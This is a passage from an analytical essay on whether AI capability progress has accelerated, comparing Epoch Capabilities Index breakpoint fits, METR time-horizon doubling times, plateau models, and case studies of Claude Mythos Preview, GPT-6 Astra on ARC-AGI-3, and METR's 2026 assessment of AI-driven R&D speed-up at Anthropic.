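| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 3.3 | 1.4 years |

In this edition, the rate from o1-preview to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) was again about 16 points a year. That is nearly five times the early rate if the early period starts with GPT-4, but one and a half times if it starts with DeepMind's Gopher. Starting instead with Google's GLaM, which came out five days after Gopher, lowers the early rate from 10.3 to 8.3 points a year.

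GPT-4 is an awkward starting point because it scored about 7 points higher than GPT-3.5 had a year earlier, and the highest score then barely rose for another year. A trend that starts with GPT-4 therefore includes the slow year but not the gain before it. Starting with older models means relying on less evidence. Epoch accepted some models from before 2023 with only three benchmark results, and its interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110. An analysis therefore has to report results from several starting points.

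### Why Epoch has two pairs of rates

Epoch estimates on one page that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it, but on another page it gives 6 and 14.

The higher pair comes from Epoch AI's analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set records. Epoch AI tested 5,000 possible dates for a change of pace. The best fit put the change on 8 April 2024, with gains of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The broken line had a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for the straight line, and a lower BIC is better. Adding the break reduced the misfit by about 9, which was more than the 5.7 penalty for the extra parameters.

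By the usual conversion, that difference in BIC multiplies the odds of a break over a steady trend by between five and six. Someone who began with no preference should now put the chance of a break at about 85 percent. This is decent evidence, but it probably overstates the case for a break a little. BIC penalizes the breakpoint as one adjustable quantity, but choosing among 5,000 dates makes it easier to fit chance patterns than adjusting an ordinary slope does. If the breakpoint counted as two quantities, the broken line's BIC advantage would shrink from 3.4 to 0.6.

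Epoch also drew 2,000 random samples of the record results, with repeats allowed, and the broken line had the lower BIC in about 80 percent of them. A similar exercise gave a 90 percent interval of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up. The date of the break could have been anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

Epoch AI calculated the lower pair of rates from data to September 2026, starting with GPT-4 and grouping models by type instead of date. Scores rose by 6 points a year across ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. They rose by 14 points a year across thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Starting with GPT-4 lowers the first rate because it leaves out the rapid gains before that model.

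These two lines also don't have to meet. In September 2024 the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other, a step equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. A broken line can't include a step, so fitting the same gain makes one of its slopes steeper or moves the break. That probably explains part of the difference between 15 and 14.

A step in September 2024 may also explain why the broken line bends in April, five months before the first reasoning models came out. A broken line fitted to a step and a new slope tends to put the break too early. Here, the two separate lines cross in early February if they are extended back from September. The April date is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning models weren't the cause.

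Models without reasoning give a better reason to doubt that reasoning explains all of the acceleration. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, and then by 11 points in the following year. Progress among these models therefore sped up too, unless the slow period after GPT-4 was due to chance or an error in GPT-4's score.

### Eight curves on four measures

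Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough test so far. It compared eight curves on each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. In the formulas, y is the score and t is time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
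|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for models with and without reasoning | A step and a new slope |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more gently |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises, at a rate that depends on p |
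| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch scored the curves by expanding-window validation and chose in advance to judge them mainly on prediction errors up to six months ahead. The conclusions held for all four ways it prepared the data. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score on each day, because a developer that releases models more often can otherwise seem to be improving them faster.

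All the measures except WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, the reasoning split predicted best. It showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as for models without reasoning. But several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, and the ranking sometimes changed when the researchers removed single results or short stretches of data, so they couldn't settle on a growth rate. This matters for long forecasts because a hyperbola and a pair of straight lines that give similar values for next spring can differ greatly by 2030.

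On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this is because developers haven't trained their models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Another explanation is that the test had little chance of finding a break, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and the first forecasts start in January 2025, when some reasoning models were already out.

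The success of the reasoning split deserves some suspicion. Epoch tested each fitted curve on later results, but it chose the curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well. The ECI test starts from data up to June 2024, when nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models because none existed. Epoch also points out that the split doesn't separate reasoning from other changes. Over the same few months, developers gave models more computing power for each answer and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Any of these could have caused the speed-up.

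The three measures that agree are not independent pieces of evidence, because they cover largely the same models from the same few companies, and FrontierMath results go into both the mathematics index and the ECI. Two independent tests that each made a break five times as likely would together make it 25 times as likely, but these measures can't be combined that way, since one unusually weak model in 2023 or one unusually strong one in 2024 would affect all three. Their agreement does suggest that the break isn't a quirk of one scoring formula, although new kinds of test could still affect several measures at once, as Lewis suspected of the ECI and the time horizon.

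All three are also largely about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have worked hard on them. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with no automatic check. Its study therefore supports a claim of faster progress in programming and mathematics, but not the broader claim that AI progress doubled its pace.

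### METR's doubling times

METR measures pace by how many days the time horizon takes to double. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives this doubling time for the original set of 170 tasks and an enlarged set of 228.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

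The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 196 days, and about 17-fold with one of 89 days. The periods differ even more than the table shows, because the 196-day figure includes the fast years after 2024.

Some of the measured speed comes from the choice of tasks. On the new tasks, two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35 and 57 percent shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55 percent longer, which makes the trend since 2023 steeper. The figure for the whole period stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. METR thinks the new collection is better but acknowledges that it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. Only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have times from people who did them, and the other 26 times are estimates.

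Some of the best evidence for a faster pace is a guess made beforehand. METR's original paper, in March 2025, reported that time horizons had been doubling every seven months and added that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that this was pretty speculative because only six data points supported it. Over the next nine months, the horizon grew about sixfold (METR, 2026). That is within the 3.5-fold to eightfold growth expected from doubling every three to five months, and well above the 2.4-fold growth expected from doubling every seven months.

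People who relied on the established trend were soon surprised again. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasts she had made a month earlier, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 already reached about 12 hours in February.

Opus 4.6 by itself is weak evidence, though. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 in January ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which already included 12 hours (720 minutes). *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the intervals are so wide that the trend is visible over several years but not over a few months. It also argues that METR's results fail to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the difference was obvious to anyone who used both.

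In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had exaggerated the growth in time horizons. The software that fits each AI model's success curve had been applying an unintended penalty for steepness. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this made the curves too shallow, which tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent.

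The effect on the trend is small, because 20 percent is about a third of a doubling. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Opus 4.5, two years later, had one of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 749 days, or one every 116 days. If the correction had lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20 percent, the doubling time would be 122 days. The 89-day figure predates the correction and is probably slightly too short, but the correction is too small to bring it back to 196 days.

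Other reasonable choices make a bigger difference. The horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the public tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) Fitting different curves lowers recent horizons by up to 35 percent, and allowing for errors in the task times might lower them by about 30 percent, though that figure is very uncertain. At a doubling time of 89 days, even a 40 percent cut equals only about two months of progress. But nearly all of these changes affect the strongest models most. If horizons are overestimated more as models approach the longest tasks, the trend looks steeper than it is, as well as higher.

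Extra flexibility also made predictions worse in one of METR's checks. METR normally lets each AI model's success curve have its own steepness. When it held back one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results, using a single steepness for all the models gave better predictions.

### The case for a plateau

Epoch's eight curves did not include an S-curve, which speeds up, passes an inflection point and then levels off. A sharp rise could be the middle of an S-curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

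They measured errors in minutes rather than in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of 100 percent for GPT-4, whose horizon was about 5 minutes, counts for much less than an error of 10 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 162 minutes. The result therefore depends mostly on the last few models, and a poor fit in the years when the horizon grew from seconds to minutes adds very little to the total error.

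An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the inflection point. The record was about 91 minutes in April 2025 and 110 in July, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 but not among the 15 models, had already reached 289 minutes on the same tasks, though with a huge margin of error. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date, METR published its result for Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon was 719 minutes, or 431 without the public tasks. Both figures are well above the implied ceiling, so that S-curve was clearly wrong.

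Ge and colleagues put more weight on the idea behind a second model, which treats the horizon as a product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is the underlying language model's ability, "reasoning" is the quality of its reasoning training (zero for models without any), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each technology follows its own S-curve. In their fit, the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own in June 2026. They prove that a product of such curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, keeps growing until the last inflection point and then levels off. Growth that looks exponential may therefore come from a series of breakthroughs, and it would end if the breakthroughs stopped.

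This model was supposed to stay close to METR's long-run trend until about July 2026 and fall below it afterwards. A time horizon that doubled every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes would reach about six hours by that date. Opus 4.6 already had a horizon twice that long in February. The comparison is rough because the tasks had changed in the meantime, but this lengthened GPT-5's horizon by only 55 percent, too little to explain the difference. The forecasts from both the two-part model and the long-run exponential seem to have been too low.

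Progress could still level off. Anyone can refit the S-curve with a higher ceiling, and Ge and colleagues say they offer it as a plausible alternative, not a forecast. They also admit that they judged their curves on the same data they used to fit them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the standard objection that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so until growth slows, tiny differences in the data can produce completely different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

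*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar point with a more careful model, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI system together. Its author tried four shapes for the growth of ability on a logarithmic scale: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four did about equally well at fitting the results up to December 2025 and at predicting single results left out of the fit. But the curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually reach any length.

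Leaving out single results mostly tests whether a curve can fill gaps in the past, which is easier than predicting later models. Expanding-window validation is closer to forecasting, but it too can only test a curve against results that already exist. The METR data can't yet show whether growth will level off at a horizon of several weeks. METR's current tasks couldn't detect that levelling off, because Claude Mythos Preview had reached their 16-hour limit by May 2026.

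*METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts that growth will slow, but not plateau, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget. The reasoning is that a company can quickly multiply its spending on something small, but not on something that already takes much of its money.

### How soon a test can notice a change

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect a change of pace. They simulated AI models whose true ability suddenly began to grow twice as fast, generated benchmark scores for them, and gave the method only the scores. The method fits a broken line to the leading models and reports an acceleration if the later slope is steep enough compared with the earlier one. With moderate noise, and if every new model improved at the faster rate, it detected the change after two to three months.

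Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, a fourfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of models sped up.

This speed comes with false alarms. Ho and colleagues ran the method on simulated data with no change of pace, and it still found one 38 percent of the time on average, with a range from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Because the method searches for the best place to put a break, it will often find one even when the pace is steady.

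Suppose the pace doubles in 20 out of 100 periods and the method detects all 20. It would also raise a false alarm in about 30 of the other 80, so only about two in five alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

They also ran the method on the real scores available in late 2025. It found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. That is just below their twofold threshold, so the best-known acceleration in recent AI would not have counted as one. The threshold is arbitrary, and this near miss shows that a yes-or-no answer adds little to the estimated size of the change and its margin of error.

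In practice, people took much longer than three months to notice. If the pace changed in spring 2024, METR's tentative remark came nearly a year later, and the results supporting it didn't come until the end of 2025.

A slowdown would be just as hard to see at first. In Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5 had stood as the record for twelve weeks, while the reasoning trend had risen to about 165. But the trend's 90 percent range for a new record at that date was about 162 to 171, so even a model that barely beat Fable 5 would have been consistent with no change of pace.

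## Judging whether a new model breaks the trend

People usually argue about a new AI model in the week it comes out, when the record holds one new result and nothing after it. At that point nobody can tell a jump from a change of pace. They can still measure how far the result lies from the earlier trend, and whether that distance is unusual:

1. Choose the comparison series, meaning both the tests and the models, before seeing the new score.
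2. Fit a line to the earlier models only.
3. Measure how far the new score lies above the line on its release date, and divide by the yearly rate to get the years ahead.
4. Compare that distance with the line's error.
5. Wait for the next model and measure it against the same line.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a different set of benchmarks. On that index, its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so the model was about five months ahead. (The figures come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the technical report that Anthropic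 published with its next model.)

The line rests on only eight models, though. The usual 95 percent range for one new result is

± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the typical distance of the earlier models from the line, n is the number of earlier models, x is the new model's date and x̄ is the average of the earlier dates. The multiplier t is 2.45 for eight earlier models. The last term grows as x moves away from x̄, because a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the prediction at more distant dates.

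If the eight models were released at even intervals and the ninth followed after the same interval, the range extends about 3.1 times s, the typical scatter, above and below the trend. Mythos Preview's gap of 5.8 points would be far outside the range if s were 1 point, but just inside it if s were 2 points, because the range would then extend 6.2 points.

Even a result outside the range may be less surprising than it looks, because people run this test mainly on models that have already impressed them. If the trend is perfectly steady, each release has a 2.5 percent chance of landing above the range. Over twenty releases, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent.

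Anthropic also calculated how much the slope had changed, which is a much less stable measure. Progress sped up 1.86-fold with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. In the second case, the new line covers only two months and ends at the model being judged, so its slope depends mostly on that model's score.

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored about 1 point above the old line, which put it less than a month ahead of it. This is weak evidence that progress has returned to the old trend. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it did not extend the frontier series, and Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new class of larger models. Nine days was also too short for Anthropic to have used one model much in building the other.

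Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Mythos Preview's gains came largely from more or better pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. He estimated that training took about 10²⁷ operations, roughly in line with the long-run trend for leading models. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI, but kept the details private. Under either explanation, the model could be a single jump that doesn't lastingly change the pace of progress.

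### Anthropic's models or everyone's

Anthropic's line includes only Anthropic's models. Suppose two companies both improve by 12 points a year, and one is 6 points behind the other. If the company that is behind releases a model that matches the leader's, that model is six months ahead of the company's own trend but exactly on the trend for the leading models, so the best AI is no better than expected.

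Ramez Naam, a technology writer, therefore put Mythos Preview on the public scale, with every developer's models, and found a much less impressive result. At least one score in his graph didn't match Epoch's, but *How good is Mythos?*, a more careful comparison blogged about four weeks after the announcement, reached a similar result. It used Epoch's published code and the benchmark scores in Anthropic's system card, and also measured the model's lead on individual tests.

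| Comparison | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic's models only | 5 to 7 |
| Epoch's benchmarks, all developers | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| A revised set of benchmarks, all developers | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| Anthropic's score converted to Epoch's scale, all developers | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 |
| SWE-bench Pro | About 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, without web search | 1.2 |

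The ten-month figure for SWE-bench Verified is the least reliable. The best score had hardly moved for nearly a year, so a large gain was being compared with a modest rate of progress. Mythos Preview also scored 93.9 percent, or about 470 of the 500 problems. OpenAI's audit had found about 82 of the 500 faulty, leaving 418 others, so the model must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones. It may have seen some of the answers in training.

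SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of programming problems, has the same weakness to some degree. Anthropic's estimates of how much the model had memorised were higher for SWE-bench Pro than for SWE-bench Verified. Dropping SWE-bench Pro lowers Mythos Preview's estimated index score by 0.9 points, equivalent to most of a month of progress.

The date assigned to a model matters about as much. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models from their public release but Mythos Preview from the publication of its system card. The public still couldn't use Mythos Preview when the post appeared. Dating it two months later would erase its lead over the all-developer trend.

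Pooling data from several developers can also show a change of pace when no single company's growth rate has changed. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If one company has 90 percent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company speeds up.

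The all-developer series is the right comparison for the history of AI as a whole, and Mythos Preview was one or two months ahead on it by most estimates. Judging whether AI tools are speeding up research at Anthropic requires Anthropic's own series, since another company's progress is little evidence of that. But a company that trails can also speed up by copying or by spending more, so readers need to consider its inputs alongside its own series.

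### Seven months or three weeks on cyber tasks

Most of the excitement about Mythos Preview concerned its ability to break into computers, but two careful estimates of how far it is ahead of the trend in this area differ widely. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model 0.75 months ahead on cyber tests, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) puts it about seven months ahead, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

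Part of the gap comes from testing two versions of the model. Some evaluators had an early checkpoint, a copy saved before training finished, and the partners received a much stronger version in April. Epoch AI found that the early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The April version was well ahead of it.

The choice of tests accounts for much of the rest. On CyberGym, in which models must crash programs with known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 81.8 percent. The blog post treats this as its best evidence against a large jump. Epoch thinks the test is essentially saturated, partly because some descriptions of the flaws are too vague to identify the right one. Close scores on it are therefore weak evidence that the models were equally good.

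Epoch could also use two newer and harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in which models must produce working attacks on real software. Mythos Preview made some of its largest gains on these tests. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index using the same kind of formula as the ECI, so large gains on hard tests raise the overall score.

The blog post instead fitted a trend to each test and took the median lead. If a model is 0, 0.5, 1, 12 and 15 months ahead of trend on five tests, its median lead is 1 month and its mean lead is 5.7 months. Using the median keeps one freak result from distorting the estimate, but it discards a real advance that appears on fewer than half of the tests.

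Some results fitted neither method. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), succeeding in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt, so this was a smaller advance than it might seem. On a harder simulation, the April version succeeded in three of ten attempts, when every other model had failed all ten. Epoch had to leave out this result because AISI didn't publish the average number of steps completed.

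For writing attacks, Epoch's seven months is the better estimate, because it covers the version that partners used and relies on tests where scores could still rise. It is a weaker test of the trend, because two of the benchmarks that drive it came out after the model did. It also leaves out the separate skill of finding flaws, for which the evidence is mostly a count of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations. That count was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May.

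That rise coincided with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models for the partners, so it may reflect a much bigger search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the new model was better at judging which ones mattered.

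### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games whose rules players have to discover. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September, less than six months later.

Astra scored 167 on the ECI, about 2 points above Epoch's trend for reasoning models at that date. The trend rises 14 points a year, so Astra was less than two months ahead of it, well within the trend's range for a new record.

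Both results can be true because a benchmark score is an S-shaped function of capability. Opus 4.6 had about 155 points on the ECI. Fitting the index's formula to the benchmark scores of Opus 4.6 (0.5 percent) and Astra (62.7 percent) gives these scores for models in between.

| ECI score | 155 | 158 | 161 | 164 | 167 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 score on the fitted curve | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 28% | 63% |

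Equal steps on the index produce almost no gain in score at first and then a surge. But the curve has to be very steep to do this, about eleven times as steep as for the common-sense test WinoGrande. The curve may not fully explain the surge. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, when no model in Epoch's data had passed 162.5 on the index, and the curve gives only about 16 percent at that value. Models may have improved faster at this kind of game than in general, perhaps because developers had started training for it. That would barely change the index, which averages over dozens of tests.

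Whether Astra was ahead of the trend on ARC-AGI-3 itself also depends on the scale. The best score rose by 29.7 percentage points in the four months to July, or 7.4 a month. Astra then added 32.5 points in six weeks, which would have taken 4.4 months at that rate, so it was about three months ahead. In log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share solved, the score rose by 4.5 in the first four months, or 1.1 a month, and by 1.4 in the next six weeks, so Astra was almost exactly on trend. Both trends are based on only two scores, one of which is so close to zero that a few lucky moves could shift it noticeably.

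ARC Prize published a second score for Astra on the same day, 99.9 percent. The same model ran in a different harness, the software that passes a model its observations and manages what it keeps in memory. The 62.7 percent score comes from a standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every developer, while the 99.9 percent score comes from one with memory features that OpenAI designed.

No time passed between the two results, so the difference can't be progress over time. Changing the harness raised the log odds by 6.4, more than the whole gain of 5.8 since March. A trend line from March's 0.5 percent to September's 99.9 percent would combine the effect of new software with the effect of better models. The higher figure is useful to anyone who wants to know what Astra can do with good support, but it belongs in a separate series, which would have to start with older models running in similar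 harnesses.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

By autumn 2026, enough later models had come out to revisit the question Mythos Preview had raised. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

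For its main measurement, METR used the same index on which Mythos Preview had stood out. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it.

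The size of the speed-up varies a good deal with the method.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

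The first two rows differ mainly because METR had newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these models matter a great deal. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one step at Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks that account no longer works once the internal models are included.

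Adding unreleased models only at the end of a series can also make the line steeper, because a company's latest internal models are always ahead of its public ones. At the old rate of 15 points a year, a model recorded two months before its release gains 2.5 points on the others, which is too little to explain a doubling of the rate.

Including other developers lowers the figure from 1.9 to 1.4, which raises the same dispute as before. Globaia reports two possible explanations from METR. One is that Anthropic trailed the leading companies in 2025, so some of its later speed came from catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. The other is that other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which made those models look better than they were and would mean 1.4 is too low.

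Results from the new models also don't fully distinguish a jump from a change of pace. In November, the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph and reported that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well too (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Like METR, dprkay found that a jump alone does not fit. So, at least for Anthropic's own models, the later results have ruled out the simplest explanation of Mythos Preview, a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

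METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. People still directed the research, and AI mainly assisted them.

That 80 percent is much harder to check than the slope. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's.

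How much a twelvefold productivity gain would speed up research depends on how far research is limited by things other than labour, such as computing power for experiments. In April Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall pace would take roughly a fortyfold gain in productivity, while Greenblatt thought that a fourfold gain would raise the pace 1.75-fold. If each relationship follows a power law, a twelvefold gain would multiply the pace by 1.6 on Anthropic's assumption and by 2.7 on Greenblatt's. The polls could therefore fit almost any of METR's estimates even if everyone had answered accurately.

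Anthropic's own published figures had been lower. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In September, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

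These figures are closer together than the wording around them suggests. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 1.7, 1.97 and 2, so we can't tell from the data whether Anthropic had passed a doubling on any particular date. Yet Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold for stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

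Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. It also says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. His reason is serious, but the public can only partly inspect the slope and has to take the explanation for it on trust.

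The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR says this is one reason its estimate could be too high, along with the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between progress on tests and progress in real work is large and growing. He uses data from inside OpenAI on the length of real research tasks that its systems complete 80 percent of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's time-horizon trend implied. Naam had hardly any data from Anthropic, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied. If the same gap exists at Anthropic, the pace of its progress in useful work less than doubled, even if the pace on benchmarks doubled.

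METR's 20 November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Earlier that month, Globaia listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the ECI record holder, with a score of 174.

Fable 5.2's score can't be compared directly with Astra's 167, because Epoch has recalculated the scale since September, moving GPT-4 from about 126 to 122. But Epoch fixes GPT-5 at 150 in every edition. Fable 5.2 scores 24 points higher than GPT-5, which came out about fifteen months earlier, in August 2025. That is a gain of 19 points a year, compared with the 14 to 16 that Epoch had measured for reasoning models. The difference is in the same direction as METR's figure of 1.4 times for all developers, but it depends on one model.
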